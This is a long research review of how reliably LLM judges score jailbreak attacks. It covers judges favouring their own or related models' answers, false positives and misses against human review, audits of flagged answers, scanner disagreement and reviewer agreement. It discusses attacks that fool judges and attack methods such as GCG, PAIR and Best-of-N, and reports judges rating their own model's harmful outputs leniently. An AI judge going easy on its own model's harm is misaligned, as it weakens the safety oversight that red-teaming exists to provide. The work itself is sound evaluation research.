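Human spot checks work well when one exploit accounts for most of an attacker's reported successes. If 94% of them came from the same harmless pattern, a reader would notice after a few examples. Rarer exploits are easier to miss. A random sample of 30 reported successes has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of containing no example of an exploit that accounts for 5% of them.

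To test directly for false positives, reviewers also need to sample only from reported successes. Guo and colleagues' 132 pairs came from whole conversations, including turns before any success. Agreement on those early turns provides little evidence about false positives among the answers that GPT-4o scored 5.

Even then, reviewers must be able to recognise the error. Anyone can see that "Thought process:" is not a solution, but convincing fake answers like those in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments are much harder to spot. An attacker that learned to elicit such answers from its target could fool both a different judge and human reviewers who lack the relevant expertise.

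## Do judges favour answers from their own model or model family?

Testers sometimes use one model as both target and judge, or take both from the same developer. If a judge is too lenient toward its own model's answers, it misses some harmful ones, and the attack success rate (ASR) measured for that target is too low. This affects comparisons between models most, because other targets' ASRs aren't lowered in the same way.

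This leniency may be self-preference or family preference, as when one GPT model grades another. Both differ from self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from other models' text. A judge can recognise its own answers and still grade them fairly, or favour them without recognising them, for example because it rates highly the style it writes in.

### Better answers or favouritism?

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If the two models were equally good, a fair judge would pick each about 50 times, which would put this judge's bias at about 20 percentage points. If its own answers are better on 65 of the questions, the bias is only 5 points.

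Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) brought wide attention to self-preference with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had models judge news summaries and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Their measure compared the scores a judge gave its own summaries with those it gave other models' summaries, so a model that wrote better summaries could look biased.

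*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference by taking the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers and subtracting an estimate of how often those answers are really better. This estimate, the "gold" win rate, comes from a vote by three other models. In one comparison on 500 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time. Its gold win rate was 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers, although it would seem to favour itself slightly if compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the gold verdicts matched human ones on only 74 of 100 pairs.

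Many judges overrated their own answers by this measure, and small judges did so the most. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. Style, which also sways judges of harm, explained part of the effect. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in one style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

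Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people instead of models to measure quality, and separated self-preference from family preference. In simplified form, they modelled each judge's score as

a + b × human rating + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

Here a represents how lenient or strict the judge is in general, and b represents how closely its scores follow the human ratings. If a = 0, b = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the judge gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

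In a study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, at around 0.02 for the strongest models on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so this was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers acknowledge that some of the measured bias may be real quality that the human raters overlooked.

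### Favouritism or ordinary mistakes?

Even after controlling for quality, some apparent favouritism may be guessing. In the invented example, suppose the judge picks its own answer on 58 of the 65 questions where that answer is better, and on 12 of the 35 where it is worse. The judge answered those 35 questions badly, so it may also be bad at judging them, and some of the 12 votes may be guesses.

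Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favour their own answers by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and asking the judge again. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer on 12 of 35 questions, and picks the other model's inferior answer on 10 of the 35, only 2 of the 12 wrong votes for itself suggest favouritism.

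They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, ordinary uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older methods measured. The table shows the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests.

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for other models' inferior answers (points) |
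|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose inferior answers about half the time, whoever had written them, as it would if it chose at random. Random choice gives a model about half the votes even if it rarely writes the better answer, which probably explains most of the 41.7 points that Chen and colleagues measured. The correction also reverses the trend with size. Larger models wrongly vote for themselves less often, but more of those wrong votes are specific to their own answers.

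The 89.6% needs careful reading because the older measure counted every vote a judge cast for its own inferior answer as self-preference, so even a judge that guessed at random would have scored 50%. The size of the remainder is more informative. Excluding four experiments on news summaries, judges voted for their own inferior answers about 39% of the time on average, about 5 points above the rate for other models' answers.

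The remainder also varies widely. It was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 experiments and reached 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking judges to reason before voting did not reliably reduce it, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

The news summaries gave the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. These judges may be harsh on their own writing, but the replacement summaries may also have been better than the ones they replaced. The method requires only that both summaries lose to the same rival, so one could still be much better than the other. Two stricter ways of choosing replacements gave results consistent with the main ones, but Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching is harder when quality is subjective.

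### Pass-or-fail grading

Red-teaming judges usually read one answer and give a verdict on it, and do not choose between two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied a similar kind of grading, in which the judge decides whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Twelve models served as both writers and judges. Some criteria were ones a program could check, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code passed a particular test. The researchers therefore knew which answers had failed, and calculated

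share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that guesses passes both at the same rate and gets a ratio of 1, so this measure already allows for ordinary uncertainty. The table gives the ratios for some of the judges, with 95% intervals. No program could check the answers in the medical conversations, so a majority vote of five models served as a proxy for ground truth.

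| Judge | Following instructions | Programming | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
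| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 for programming overstates its favouritism. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests, so it rarely passed any model's failures, and a ratio between two small rates can be very large. Bugs in a strong model's code are also harder to spot. A majority vote of five judges from different families passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. Much of the ratio of 20 probably comes from bugs that would fool most judges, although GPT-5 was one of the five judges.

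Difficulty does not seem to explain all of it. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. But gpt-oss-120b's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, which could be chance.

Judges also favoured answers from related models. GPT-5 marked failed programming answers as passing about 12 times as often when they came from gpt-oss-120b, a related model, as when they came from unrelated models. The two Claude judges favoured each other's answers by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7.

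The medical results show how such ratios can affect a final score. Adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points too high out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.5 points too high, and the small Gemma 3 4B's was 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself was almost exactly fair. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault, such as failing to give accurate information. This is worrying for red teaming, where the judge's task is to find faults.

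The study also supports the link Panickssery and colleagues drew between self-preference and self-recognition. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition need not be the cause, since code typical of a model may be both easier for it to recognise and more convincing to it.

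### Four families judging one another

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied only family preference, so no judge graded its own answers. Models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared how much support each judge gave them. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, with ties counted as half. A simpler measure, which compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the other three, is also affected by answer quality. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not at all, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The table gives both measures. The researchers calculated the gain from unrounded figures.

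| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Gain from a related judge (points) | Obvious measure of bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | 0 |

All four model families did better when the judge came from their own family, by 6.7 points on average (95% interval 5.3–8.4). Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect.

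Uncertainty, rather than favouritism, could still explain part of the result for Yi. An erratic judge pulls every family's support towards 0.5, which helps a family that usually loses. The Yi judge changed its verdict on 53% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and its support for Yi's answers was almost exactly 0.5. Uncertainty does not explain the results for Qwen and Llama, whose own judges moved support for them further from 0.5, or for Gemma, whose own judge raised its support from below 0.5 to above it.

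Familiarity may partly explain why judges favour their own family. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not treat this as proof of a cause, because something else could make the text both more predictable to a related judge and more likely to be favoured by it.

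The 6.7-point gain may also understate the preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Across the panel, judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. The gain on the remaining pairs was 21 points, but those pairs are not a fair sample because some judges were far more consistent than others.

### Does the same happen when judges grade harm?

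None of these experiments had judges grade replies to attacks, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately avoided harmful requests. Models can rate an action as less risky when it is presented as their own, which suggests that favouritism could extend to safety judgements. Two recent safety benchmarks include the judge itself or models from its family among the targets, and neither shows a clear pattern of favouritism.

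*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as a request for help winning a child's trust. Three of the seven also judged the answers. Each judge scores an answer from 1 (safe) to 5, and the answer fails if the weighted score is at least 1.7. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%.

| Target | Share of answers that failed | Weight as a judge |
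|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 25% |

The two Claude models did best under a panel that a Claude model dominates, as self-preference and family preference would predict. But GPT-5.4 did worst even though it had a quarter of the panel's weight. Both results could just reflect how safe the models are.

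Under these weights, one point of leniency from Opus would be enough to clear many of its own borderline answers. If Opus scores an answer 2 and the others score it 1, the total is exactly 1.7 and the answer fails. If Opus lowered its score to 1, the answer would pass unless GPT-5.4 gave it at least a 4, or GPT-5.4 gave it a 3 and Gemini gave it a 5.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the panel's weights to match human verdicts. On answers that parents had labelled, the panel agreed with the parents about as well as two parents agreed with each other. This supports the panel's overall reliability, but most of its mistakes could still be on one model's answers.

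*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental-health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini played the client, revised failed attacks and judged the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only target from the same developer, had an attack success rate of 94.3%. The other seven ranged from 91.4% to 99.7%, so there is no obvious sign that the judge favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo.

However, success rates this close to 100% leave little room for favouritism to show. The attacker could also revise each attack up to five times until the judge reported harm, so an attack could count as a success even if the judge had at first excused a harmful reply. The success rates before any revision are more informative. They ranged from 52.9% to 87.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was the third lowest at 60.3%. Without an independent measure of harm, that could mean mild favouritism or none.

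An earlier example is slight evidence against judges favouring their own answers. In Zhang's study of grading instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six targets and called up to 21.9% of its own answers harmful, but at most 5.2% of GPT-4.1's.

#### Shared blind spots

A judge can undercount harmful answers from its own model without favouring that model. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 out of 100 harmful requests as harmless. As a target, it answers those 10 and refuses the other 90. As a judge, it classifies the 10 answers as harmless and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. A second target that answers 10 different requests, which the judge correctly classifies as harmful, is equally unsafe but gets an ASR of 10%.

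This judge would overlook harm in any model's answers to its 10 blind-spot requests, so the method of Roytburg and colleagues, which compares answers to the same question, would find no self-preference. The judge would still undercount the target's harmful answers, because both models share a mistaken idea of harm and the target therefore answers the same requests whose harm the judge misses. Alloula and colleagues found that judges largely apply the idea of harm they learned in training, which makes this plausible, and related models may well share such ideas. The undercount would mislead someone comparing the safety of two models as much as self-preference would.

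### The likely size of the effect, and how to measure it

The pass-or-fail ratios allow a rough estimate for red teaming. If a judge misses a share m of unrelated targets' harmful answers, and r times that share of its own, it lowers its own success rate by an extra

real rate × m × (r − 1)

Suppose 20% of answers are harmful, there are no false positives, and r is 1.5, near the upper end of the ratios outside programming. A good judge that misses 10% of harmful answers from unrelated targets would miss 15% from its own model, so it would report harmful-answer rates of 18% and 17% respectively. A poor judge that misses 40% from unrelated targets would miss 60% from its own model and report 12% and 8%. Its own model would then appear to give a third fewer harmful answers than an equally harmful rival.

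If the judge is accurate, favouritism probably changes a model's success rate by a point or two, much less than the 24-point change in one target's rate when Zhang's study reworded the instructions. Favouritism can still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, and it matters far more when the judge already misses a lot of harm. Shared blind spots could add to the undercount, but nobody has measured by how much.

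A direct experiment would send the same attacks to several models, each serving as both target and judge. People who did not know which model wrote each answer would label the harmful ones, with experts labelling those on technical subjects. The researchers would then compare how often each judge missed harm in its own answers, in its relatives' answers and in those of unrelated models. Restricting the comparison to requests that several targets had answered harmfully would isolate favouritism, while the comparison over all requests would also include shared blind spots. The researchers could also have a neutral model reword the answers, and people check that the harm remained, to measure how much depends on a familiar style.

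The main obstacle is the number of harmful answers needed. Researchers would need almost 700 from the judge's own model, and as many from other models, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 15% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues collected 1,021 human labels across five models, or about 200 per model. A target that fails 7% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would produce only about 14 harmful answers in a sample of that size. The experiment would need either much larger samples or attacks strong enough to make even the safest targets fail often.

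## How much reported attack success survives human review?

The share of answers flagged by a judge as successful attacks that human reviewers confirm varies widely. Two annotators confirmed 94.2% in *Break Me If You Can* (2026), while the annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* confirmed about 22%. Review can also raise the count if it includes answers the judge didn't flag. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), people read both flagged and unflagged answers and found that the judge had missed almost a quarter of the real successes.

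### An audit of 6,642 flagged answers

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's test set of 400 and tested them on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3-32B. They put each request to each model directly, sampling many answers, and then used four attacks: GCG, its judge-guided variant GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5. Labelling the rest would have used up the budget on plain refusals. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid annotators, who first took a ten-example quiz, to label another 4,272.

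Ratings ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that would fail in practice could still get a 5, so the labels measure compliance rather than whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

About 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful by the human labels. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The percentages must be the ones swapped, because the number of answers falls with each step in the rating from 1 to 5. The top three ratings can therefore hold at most three fifths of the answers, which rules out 78%.

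That figure depends on where the line falls between ratings 2 and 3. A 2 meant the target seemed to engage but redirected or gave incomplete information, and a 3 meant it gave some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. Two careful readers could easily rate such answers differently. Since each higher rating was given to fewer answers, between 479 and about 2,600 answers must have been rated 2. Counting them as harmful too would raise the confirmed share to between 29% and 61%.

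### Accuracy by attack and target

Schwinn and colleagues then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For this test they kept 2,746 answers, half of them harmful in each of the 20 pairings of target and attack (counting direct requests as an attack). Random guessing would be right half the time, and many of the judges did little better.

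Accuracy also depended on the pairing. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time when it was Gemma 27B. Averaged over judges and attacks, the smaller targets' answers were slightly harder to judge than the larger ones'. These differences are uncertain because each pairing has only about 137 answers on average. That gives a single accuracy figure a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the 45% could well be chance level.

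A judge might do badly only because its cutoff is in the wrong place. To check this, the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no cutoff. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three harmful answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The harmful answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect judge gets 1, and random scores give 0.5.

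On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so moving the cutoff would have helped very little. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts during its search, so the lowest AUROC would be expected there if the attack exploited the judge, but 0.48 is too close to the chance level of 0.5 to mean much by itself.

### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

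Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, in adversarial tests. Yet the HarmBench classifier was right on about 90% of the 596 ordinary validation answers that Gao used. Both results can be correct because Schwinn's audit included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged.

This screening removed most of the easy cases, including plain refusals, which most judges classify correctly. One judge had already misclassified every harmless answer that remained. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of clear answers and 53% of borderline ones. It would score about 90% on an ordinary set in which a fifth of the answers are borderline, but only 53% on a set made up entirely of borderline answers.

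A judge can also score near 50% here by flagging almost everything. If it caught 97% of the harmful answers, as the HarmBench classifier did in Gao's test, and flagged 89% of the harmless ones, its accuracy would be (0.97 + 0.11) / 2, or 54%. It could barely tell harmful from harmless among the answers that StrongREJECT flags, but it might still separate all of those answers from refusals. Screening also lowers the AUROC because it removes the pairs that are easiest to rank.

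A simpler explanation for the low share of confirmed answers is that most attempts fail. The table applies the HarmBench classifier's recall (97.4%) and false positive rate (16%) from Gao's test to sets with different shares of harmful answers.

| Share of all answers that are harmful | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 45% | 83% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 6% |

So even a judge that lost no accuracy would be right in only about a quarter of its flags if one answer in 20 were harmful. StrongREJECT's error rates may differ from these, but a judge could get 22% without guessing. The share of harmful answers may also explain part of the 94.2% in *Break Me If You Can*, where the attack usually worked and three models voted on each answer.

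The coin-flip result is therefore too broad a claim about judges in general, but it still casts doubt on reported success rates. Those rates count only flagged answers, and the audit suggests that using a specialised safety model as a second judge is little help in deciding which of them are real successes. All four judges in the comparison were models of this type, not large general models like those that came closest to human labels in Bin Safi's study.

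The audit also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the answers it passed as harmless. Any correction based on these labels can therefore only lower the success rate. For example, if a judge flags half of all answers with a precision of 60%, the corrected rate is 30%. But if its recall is 75%, the real rate is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%.

### Best-of-N falls from first to last

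Schwinn and colleagues open their paper with an example in which Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the methods when an automated judge scored the attacks. When they multiplied each method's ASR by the judge's precision, Best-of-N came last.

Suppose, for example, that Best-of-N appears to break 90% of requests but only 20% of its flagged answers are harmful. Its corrected ASR is 18%. If direct requests appear to succeed 40% of the time, with a precision of 60%, their corrected ASR is 24%. The order reverses because the method with more attempts has collected more false positives, as the formula for repeated sampling predicts.

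Multiplying by precision makes sense if the search stops at the first flagged answer. If it continues, each further flagged answer to the same request adds a chance of real success. With a precision of 20%, the same formula gives a 20% chance that at least one answer is harmful after one flagged answer, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Schwinn and colleagues plot this probability for each attack and recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as broken. Best-of-N therefore ranks last partly because of the stopping rule. It might recover much of its lead with a longer search, though less than the formula implies, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will often wrongly flag the next.

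The reversal also has little bearing on the original Best-of-N study, in which Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves. The problem is with later comparisons that run Best-of-N with an automated judge and report the result without human review.

### Do optimised attacks draw worse answers?

Schwinn and colleagues found no trend toward more harmful answers as an attack's search went on. Human ratings stayed roughly level, the judges' scores did not rise consistently, and the answers became no easier to judge. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judges' scores. That could not explain a flat trend for GCG, which uses no judge during its search.

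The screening could also explain the flat line, an explanation partly accepted in the paper's appendix. The ratings cover only flagged answers, so they measure how harmful an answer is once the target has stopped refusing, but not how often it stops. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 2 answers in 100 at the start of a search and 60 in 100 at the end. If the average human rating stayed the same, the line would be flat even though the attack was producing 30 times as many harmful answers. This would fit the view that attacks mainly break down refusals and do not make the answers themselves more harmful.

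A later study, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), supports that reading. It also had people label only flagged answers, estimated the judge's precision, and applied the repeated-sampling formula to each request before averaging. The correction lowered the success rates, most of all for a target with a strong defence. But the optimised attack still clearly outperformed the simpler method it started from, even though an imperfect judge had guided its search, so optimisation can produce both real successes and false positives.

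### When judges agree and are wrong

Testers without human labels often take agreement between judges as a sign that the verdict is right. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a measure they call judge concordance. If a share p of the judges call an answer harmful, its concordance is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 minus the entropy of the vote. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

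The judges' concordance, averaged over all the answers to each of the 100 requests, was not reliably linked to their accuracy on the same answers. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' scores also produced no clear correlation with human ratings.

The sampling method may make agreement look like a worse guide to accuracy than it would be in an ordinary test. Suppose a request has ten labelled answers, all flagged by StrongREJECT, and nine of them are harmless. If the four judges share StrongREJECT's weakness and flag all ten, concordance is 1 and accuracy is 10%. On a set that included plain refusals, the same judges would agree just as often and be right far more often. Agreement is still a poor guide on flagged answers, where testers most need one.

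#### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets drawn from the audit. One of them, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Restricting the test to these requests raised average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the original average as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Part of this gain is probably luck. With about 27 answers per request, some requests will look easy to judge by chance, and picking the best 41 of 100 would raise the average by several points even if all were equally hard. The researchers found that the chosen requests were also easier across different targets and attacks, which suggests luck isn't the whole explanation, but they did not test the selection on new answers. Even with the gain, a judge that is wrong on 30% of a balanced set is far from reliable. A benchmark of requests that are easy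 to judge may also leave out subtler kinds of harm, so a target could do well on it and badly elsewhere.

JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label, about 35% of the balanced set. If each judge had been right 55% of the time and their errors had been unrelated, at most one judge would have been right on about 24% of the answers, so the judges share weaknesses. When exactly one of three judges was right about an answer, the fourth was right only 34% to 45% of the time.

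Selecting answers where judges disagree with human labels also selects answers that people mislabelled. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong, as the researchers' own check of 90 labelling assignments suggests, about 137 answers are mislabelled. Most of these could end up in JudgeStressTest, so up to a seventh of that dataset might penalise judges for correct judgements.

### How large is the gap elsewhere?

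The gaps are usually smaller in studies that compare a judge with people on both flagged and unflagged answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labeled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests attacks in Indian languages, reports differences of 5 to 9 points between human and automated attack success rates, with 100 answers in each language.

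Similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, so a full count of both kinds of error is more useful. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports this count for 500 answers. Its annotators did not know which model had written each answer or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 183 | 3 |
| People: safe | 43 | 271 |

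The judge agreed with human reviewers on 90.8% of the answers but reported an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with the reviewers' 37.2%. It flagged 43 safe answers as harmful and missed only three harmful ones, so few of its errors cancelled out. The researchers attribute the false alarms to safe answers that dealt with alarming subjects. They treat their published success rates as upper bounds, which is reasonable for this judge but would not be for one that misses more harmful answers.

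Stronger general models can overcount too. In an April 2026 study, GPT-5.2 judged 90% of a set of attacks on GPT-5 successful, while human reviewers judged 65% successful. For attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 100% and 85%. Each comparison covered only 20 answers, so the 25-point gap for GPT-5 amounts to five answers. But two other judges, from Anthropic and Google, also counted more successes than the human reviewers did for all four target models, so a vote among the three judges would not have removed the error.

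### When review raises the rate

To find out whether a judge undercounts, people have to read some of the answers it passed.

Timm and colleagues, mostly at the research group FAR.AI, used human review to check a judge made of three evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One scored how fully an answer complied, another how relevant it was, and the third how much of an expected list of harmful details it contained. The judge counted an attack as successful only if all three scores passed their thresholds. Members of the group's red team then labelled 600 answers. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which attacks often succeeded, and the judge had flagged half of those 400. The other 200 were drawn at random from the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks rarely succeeded.

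The judge agreed with people on 89.0% of the answers, about the same as in *SARSteer*, but it erred in the opposite direction, flagging 2.3% of the harmless answers and missing 23.6% of the successful attacks. These rates imply that people found about 245 successes among the 600 answers and the judge about 195. The researchers chose the sample to contain many flagged answers, so neither number gives a real success rate. If flagged answers are rarer in the full test, the judge probably misses a larger share of successful attacks there.

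Misses were most common for biology (33%) and least common for cybersecurity (11.4%). The judge's requirement that an answer pass three thresholds at once makes false alarms rare and misses frequent. The agreement figure may be slightly too high. After the first comparison, the team relabelled every answer on which people and the judge had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, but did not recheck those on which they had agreed. This relabelling could only remove disagreements.

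Bin Safi's eight judges also undercounted, so a reader who sees an unreviewed ASR cannot assume that it is too high.

### Vulnerability scanners

Many companies test their models with ready-made scanners, which send a large collection of attacks and report an attack success rate (ASR) for each kind. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three targets, three times each, and collected about 23,000 answers. They then had Grok 4.1 judge the same answers.

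The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They differed on 1.3% of answers in the Continuation category and 97% in the Misleading category, where the reported ASR therefore depended almost entirely on the judge.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to see which verdicts were better. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 agreed 89% of the time, though Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with a third model.

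Human review in the study was limited to one researcher, who labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted the answer as a success and the researcher had not; the other four were the reverse. Using the researcher's labels would lower the ASR in that sample by three percentage points, a much smaller change than replacing Garak's rules can make.

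Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate this margin from the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree, which is a worst case because disagreements can cancel out. If the two judges disagree on 30 answers in 100, but each flags 15 that the other passes, their attack success rates will be the same.

### How well do reviewers agree with each other?

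The gap between a judge's results and human review depends on who the reviewers are. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels from a judge and two people on the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. The judge labelled 163 harmful, one person 161 and the other 103. The judge's rate of harmful answers was therefore almost the same as the first person's but 58% higher than the second's.

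The two people agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, but most pairs were plainly harmless. The published figures imply that both called 93 pairs harmful, the first person alone another 68, and the second alone another 10, so they agreed on little more than half of the 171 pairs that at least one of them called harmful. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.664. The judge agreed more closely with the first person than the second person did.

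Agreement falls further when researchers select difficult cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automated judges had disagreed. Two of the study's researchers labelled each answer safe, harmful or ambiguous, then resolved their disagreements. Only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these (78%) and Llama Guard on 102. The other 108 have no definite label, so a success rate that includes them depends on a rule for partial compliance. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who labelled borderline prompts rather than answers.

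Agreement can also vary with the target. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers from four models on a five-point scale of harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for many raters, was 0.799 overall but ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o's answers to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. The most common disagreement was over whether an answer was a refusal or a harmless reply, which would not affect a count of harmful answers. If a target's answers are nearly all harmless, a few such disagreements are enough to lower alpha, so a low value need not mean that people were confused about harm.

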